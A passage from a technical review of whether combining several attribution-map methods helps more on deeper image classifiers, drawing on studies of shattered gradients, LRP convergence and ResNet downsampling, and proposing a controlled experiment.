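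Rieger and Hansen's comparison with human annotations, which covers three of the networks, gives the opposite order. Ten people marked the important areas on 90 images, and each map was scored by its cosine similarity to the annotation. AGG-Mean scored 0.04 higher than the best single method on VGG-19 and 0.01 higher on ResNet-50, and tied with it on ResNet-101. It scored 0.12 or 0.13 higher than the typical method on all three. The paper reports only that the standard errors are below 0.05, so the reversal may be due to chance, but the results show no sign that the benefit grows with depth.

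### Gains from optimised weights

Decker and colleagues tested more kinds of network, though they did not set out to study depth. The table shows how much aggregation lowered Infidelity. It compares the plain average only with the typical method, because the plain average never beat the best single method on this measure.

| Network | Layers | Weights | Plain average against typical method | AGG-Faith against best single method |
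|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 18 | 12 million | 8% | 11% |
| MobileNet v2 | 53 | 3.5 million | 6% | 7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 121 | 8 million | 6% | 8% |
| DeiT | 12 blocks | 6 million | 7% | 13% |
| Swin | 12 blocks | 28 million | 9% | 9% |

Among the convolutional networks, the shallowest gains the most in both columns. The two transformers have the same number of blocks, and which one gains more depends on the type of aggregation.

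The results for steadiness are just as hard to fit to a general rule. The plain average lowered the typical method's Average-Sensitivity by 29% on AlexNet, 26% on VGG-16, 32% on ResNet-18 and 35% on MobileNet v2, so the gain rose roughly with depth. But it was largest for MobileNet, which has the fewest weights (3.5 million), and smallest for VGG-16, which has the most (138 million), with AlexNet (61 million) in between. In the IROF results, by contrast, networks with more weights tended to show a larger gain over the typical method.

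The gain from aggregation varies about as much across datasets as it does across the five networks on ImageNet. Decker and colleagues also ran ResNet-18 on four smaller datasets, where AGG-Faith lowered Infidelity below the best single method by 6% (tissue), 7% (CIFAR-10), 8% (blood cells) and 12% (skin lesions). The comparison is rough because the experiments on the smaller datasets left out the Grad-CAM family, but it shows that a difference of five percentage points can arise without any change in depth.

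Comparing network families confounds depth with many other properties. VGG-19 and ResNet-101 differ in skip connections, batch normalisation, downsampling and the resolution of the last feature maps, which sets the resolution of Grad-CAM. Two networks can also differ in accuracy and training recipe, and some attribution methods work on only one of them. Comparing a digit classifier with an ImageNet classifier adds differences in image size, number of classes and task difficulty. Hesse and colleagues avoided many of these problems by comparing ResNets of 18 to 152 layers, but they did not score any combined maps.

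### What depth would have to change

A simple model shows what the hypothesis requires. As before, each method's error consists of a shared part $b$, which averaging can't remove, and an individual part. Suppose the individual parts have an expected squared size of $s^2$, and any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$. With $J$ methods, the expected gain over the typical method in squared error is

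$$\text{gain}=\Big(1-\frac{1}{J}\Big)(1-\rho)\,s^2$$

Noisier maps (a larger $s^2$) increase the gain from aggregation, and more similar errors (a larger $\rho$) reduce it. With five methods, $s^2=1$ and $\rho=0.2$, the gain is 0.64. If a deeper network raised $s^2$ to 1.5 and left $\rho$ unchanged, the gain would rise to 0.96. If it also raised $\rho$ to 0.5, the gain would be 0.60, slightly less than on the shallower network even though the maps are noisier.

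Depth could plausibly change all three quantities, and the research on why attribution maps are noisy or insensitive gives some idea of how.

### Gradients that resemble noise

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied how the gradient changes from one input to another. They started with untrained networks that take a single number as input, with 200 ReLU units in each layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, neighbouring points had similar gradients. With 24 layers, the gradients looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next. The gradients of a 50-layer network with skip connections fell between these two cases.

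The mathematics explains why. The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over all active paths from input to output, where each path contributes the product of its weights. In an untrained network, different paths are uncorrelated, so two inputs have similar gradients only to the extent that they activate the same paths. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each of two typical inputs activates half the units in a layer, and that a quarter of the units are active for both. Half of the units active for one input are then active for the other too. This halves the share of common paths at every layer, so after $L$ layers the correlation between the gradients is

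$$\frac{1}{2^L}$$

Ten layers reduce it to about 0.001. A skip connection adds a route that is always open, and the correlation then shrinks by a factor of only 3/4 per layer. With batch normalisation as well, it falls roughly as

$$\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{L}}$$

where $\beta$ is a factor by which the network scales each layer's contribution before adding it to the skip connection. For 100 layers, the theory predicts a correlation of about 0.1 when $\beta=1$ and 0.7 when $\beta=0.1$.

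This could support Rieger and Hansen's hypothesis. Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all use the gradient, but at different points. If gradients at different points are nearly unrelated, the noise in these maps is nearly independent, and averaging removes more of it. In the model above, $s^2$ rises while $\rho$ stays low. Combining Saliency with Input times Gradient would help less, because both use the gradient at the same point and so contain the same noise at any depth.

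But SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients already average many gradients, so they can remove much of this noise without being combined with other methods. A noisier gradient should hurt Saliency most. That would increase the average's gain over the typical method, but not necessarily its gain over the best one. Rieger and Hansen were impressed by the gain over the best method on ResNet-101.

The formulas also fit the IROF results poorly. VGG-19 has no skip connections, so its gradients should be far closer to white noise than those of ResNet-101, yet its gain is smaller. At least two things could explain this. First, VGG-19 also has no batch normalisation, and Balduzzi and colleagues found that without it many units in deep layers are always on or always off. Always-on units act as linear units, so the assumption behind $1/2^L$ no longer holds. Second, the theory applies only to untrained,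 fully connected networks. Balduzzi and colleagues found the same pattern in convolutional networks with CIFAR-10 images, at depths of 2 to 50 layers, but they expect training to reduce the effect. It is unclear from their experiments how much of it remains in a trained ImageNet classifier.

### Errors that several methods share

Noise can also enter the maps in a way that averaging does not prevent. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features during the forward pass. If a patch of background produces positive values at the ReLUs, the gradient passes through those ReLUs during the backward pass. In Inception v4, they observed that background regions had fairly small gradients in the upper layers, and that these grew through repeated multiplication as the gradient approached the input. More layers would allow more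 growth, though Kim and colleagues compared layers within one network, not networks of different depths.

They also tested the methods on images where the correct attribution was partly known. They covered the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with the same 10-by-10 patch of random pixels and trained a convolutional network on these images. The patch carries no information about the class, so a correct map should assign it no importance. DeepLIFT gave it very little, while Saliency, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all gave it a noticeable amount.

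Those four are among the five methods in AGG-Mean, so this error is part of $b$ in the model. If the error grows with depth, all the maps get worse together, and neither the spread nor the gain shows the decline.

Methods that change the rules of backpropagation have a more specific problem with depth. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, analysed a common version of LRP that passes on only positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix $Z_l$ without negative entries, and the map is the result of a long chain:

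$$R_{\text{input}} = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_k\, R_{\text{top}}$$

Under mild conditions, such a chain approaches a matrix of rank one, $c\gamma^\top$. Multiplying it by any vector $v$ gives $(\gamma^\top v)\,c$, which points in the direction $c$. The upper layers can then change only the scale of the map, which normalisation removes.

A chain of small matrices shows how fast this happens. Each layer has two units and passes 70% of a unit's relevance straight down and 30% to the other side. If all the relevance starts on the left in one run and on the right in another, the cosine similarity between the two results is 0 at the start, 0.72 after one layer, 0.95 after two, 0.99 after three and 0.99997 after six. By then, the relevance at the bottom layer is almost the same whichever side it started on.

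Sixt and colleagues made the same measurement on real networks by inserting random relevance at the top and comparing the results at lower layers. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the similarity reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified methods they tested. For positive-only LRP, it exceeded 0.999999 even on a six-layer network. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and the version of LRP that reduces to Input times Gradient, both of which keep negative contributions. DeepLIFT also converged when they stopped positive and negative relevance from mixing, which is good evidence that the lack of mixing causes the convergence.

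As a result, the map hardly depends on the class. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, VGG-16's LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical. Such errors usually go unnoticed on ImageNet because most of its photographs contain only one kind of object.

Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution apply a ReLU to the gradient instead, so the argument about matrices doesn't cover them, but their maps also ignored the upper layers. Sixt and colleagues found a bug in the 2018 parameter randomisation test's code that had kept Guided Backpropagation's maps identical for early layers. With their own code, the maps still barely changed as they randomised the later layers, including some convolutional ones. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts the observation but argues that these maps show the input information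 used in the decision, not a score for each input. Sarpong and Commey still use Guided Backpropagation as their example of a method that fails the test.

If an ensemble contains several such methods, they could highlight the same outlines, which have little to do with the predicted class. This would reduce the spread among the methods and the gain from aggregation, but their shared error would remain. Rieger and Hansen's main ensemble is fairly safe from this because only one of its five methods is affected, but the ten methods in Xu and colleagues' vote include both Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution.

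The problem probably doesn't get much worse in very deep networks. Positive-only LRP loses almost all information about the upper layers after six layers, so going from 50 layers to 101 can hardly matter. A milder version of LRP that keeps some negative relevance showed weaker convergence on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50. Depth might explain this, but the two networks belong to different families.

### Downsampling in ResNets

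Some apparent effects of depth may come from a design choice that coincides with it. In *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, Grabska-Barwińska (2020) combined maps from different layers of one network rather than from different methods. For each layer, she multiplied the activations by their gradients, summed across channels, took absolute values and enlarged the result to image size.

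To score a map, she removed the least important pixels first until the predicted class changed, and recorded how much of the image's signal had been removed by then. She then repeated the procedure using a map from a different image and subtracted that result. This control matters because deleting pixels in a fine, speckled pattern disrupts a network's predictions wherever the pixels lie, and the other image's map has a similar texture.

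On VGG-16, averaging the maps of all layers except the input gave the best result. On ResNet-50, averaging the top two layers was best, and adding more layers made the result slightly worse. Combining more maps helped the shallower network but not the deeper one, which is the opposite of what the complexity hypothesis would suggest for aggregating methods.

Grabska-Barwińska suspects that the quality of attribution maps drops in ResNet-50 because of how the network shrinks its feature maps. VGG-16 uses max-pooling, which keeps the highest value in each small block. ResNet-50 does this only once, near the input, and afterwards uses filters that skip every other position. Skipping leaves a fine grid in the gradients, and the quality dropped just before most of the layers that skip positions. She presents this as a hypothesis, since the two networks also differ in skip connections and layer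 sizes.

If the grid comes from downsampling, depth is not the cause. ResNet-101 shrinks its feature maps as many times as ResNet-50 does, and its 51 additional layers are all in one stage, where the resolution stays constant. The grid would therefore differ between VGG and ResNet but should be similar in the two ResNets. In an ensemble, Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients would share this error, but Grad-CAM would not, because it uses only the last feature maps.

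### A test that could settle it

A convincing test would compare networks from one family at several depths, all trained the same way. The ResNets designed for CIFAR-10 are suitable because the versions with 20, 32, 44, 56 and 110 layers all repeat the same block. On ImageNet, the versions with 50, 101 and 152 layers share a block, but those with 18 and 34 use a simpler one. A second set of networks with constant depth and increasing width would help separate the effect of the number of layers from that of the number of weights.

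Balduzzi and colleagues' experiment suggests that it would also be useful to build each network with and without skip connections. If noisy gradients make aggregation more beneficial as depth increases, the benefit should grow faster without skip connections. Networks without them lose accuracy as they get deeper, however, which complicates the comparison. It would help to compare only images that every network classifies correctly, and to use the special initialization with which Balduzzi and colleagues trained such networks with nearly 200 layers.

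Each design needs several copies trained from different random seeds, because retraining alone can change the maps considerably. Rieger and Hansen had one copy each of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and the difference between the two in the IROF results was 1.1 points. If the gain over the typical method varied between copies with a standard deviation of one point, detecting a difference of that size at two standard errors would take about seven copies at each depth.

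For every network, the experiment should measure the spread between methods, the gain over the typical method and the gain over the best one. Some details could easily distort the results:

- The best method should be chosen on one set of images and scored on another. Otherwise luck inflates its score and makes the average look worse.
- The spread depends on how concentrated the maps are. After scaling to a sum of one, two maps with a few bright pixels in different places are much further apart than two smooth maps, so the correlation between maps is needed as well.
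- A random ranking and an edge detector should go through the same tests, since the range of possible scores shifts from one network to another.
- At least two faithfulness tests are necessary, and the ensemble should be scored with and without Guided Backpropagation, whose fall accounts for most of the difference between the two ResNets.

The hypothesis predicts that the spread and the gains both rise with depth. If the spread rose but the gain over the best method stayed constant, that would mean deeper networks mainly hurt the weaker methods, and choosing a good method would work as well as averaging. If the gain over the best method rose while the spread stayed the same, it would be more likely that one strong method had declined, as on ResNet-101.
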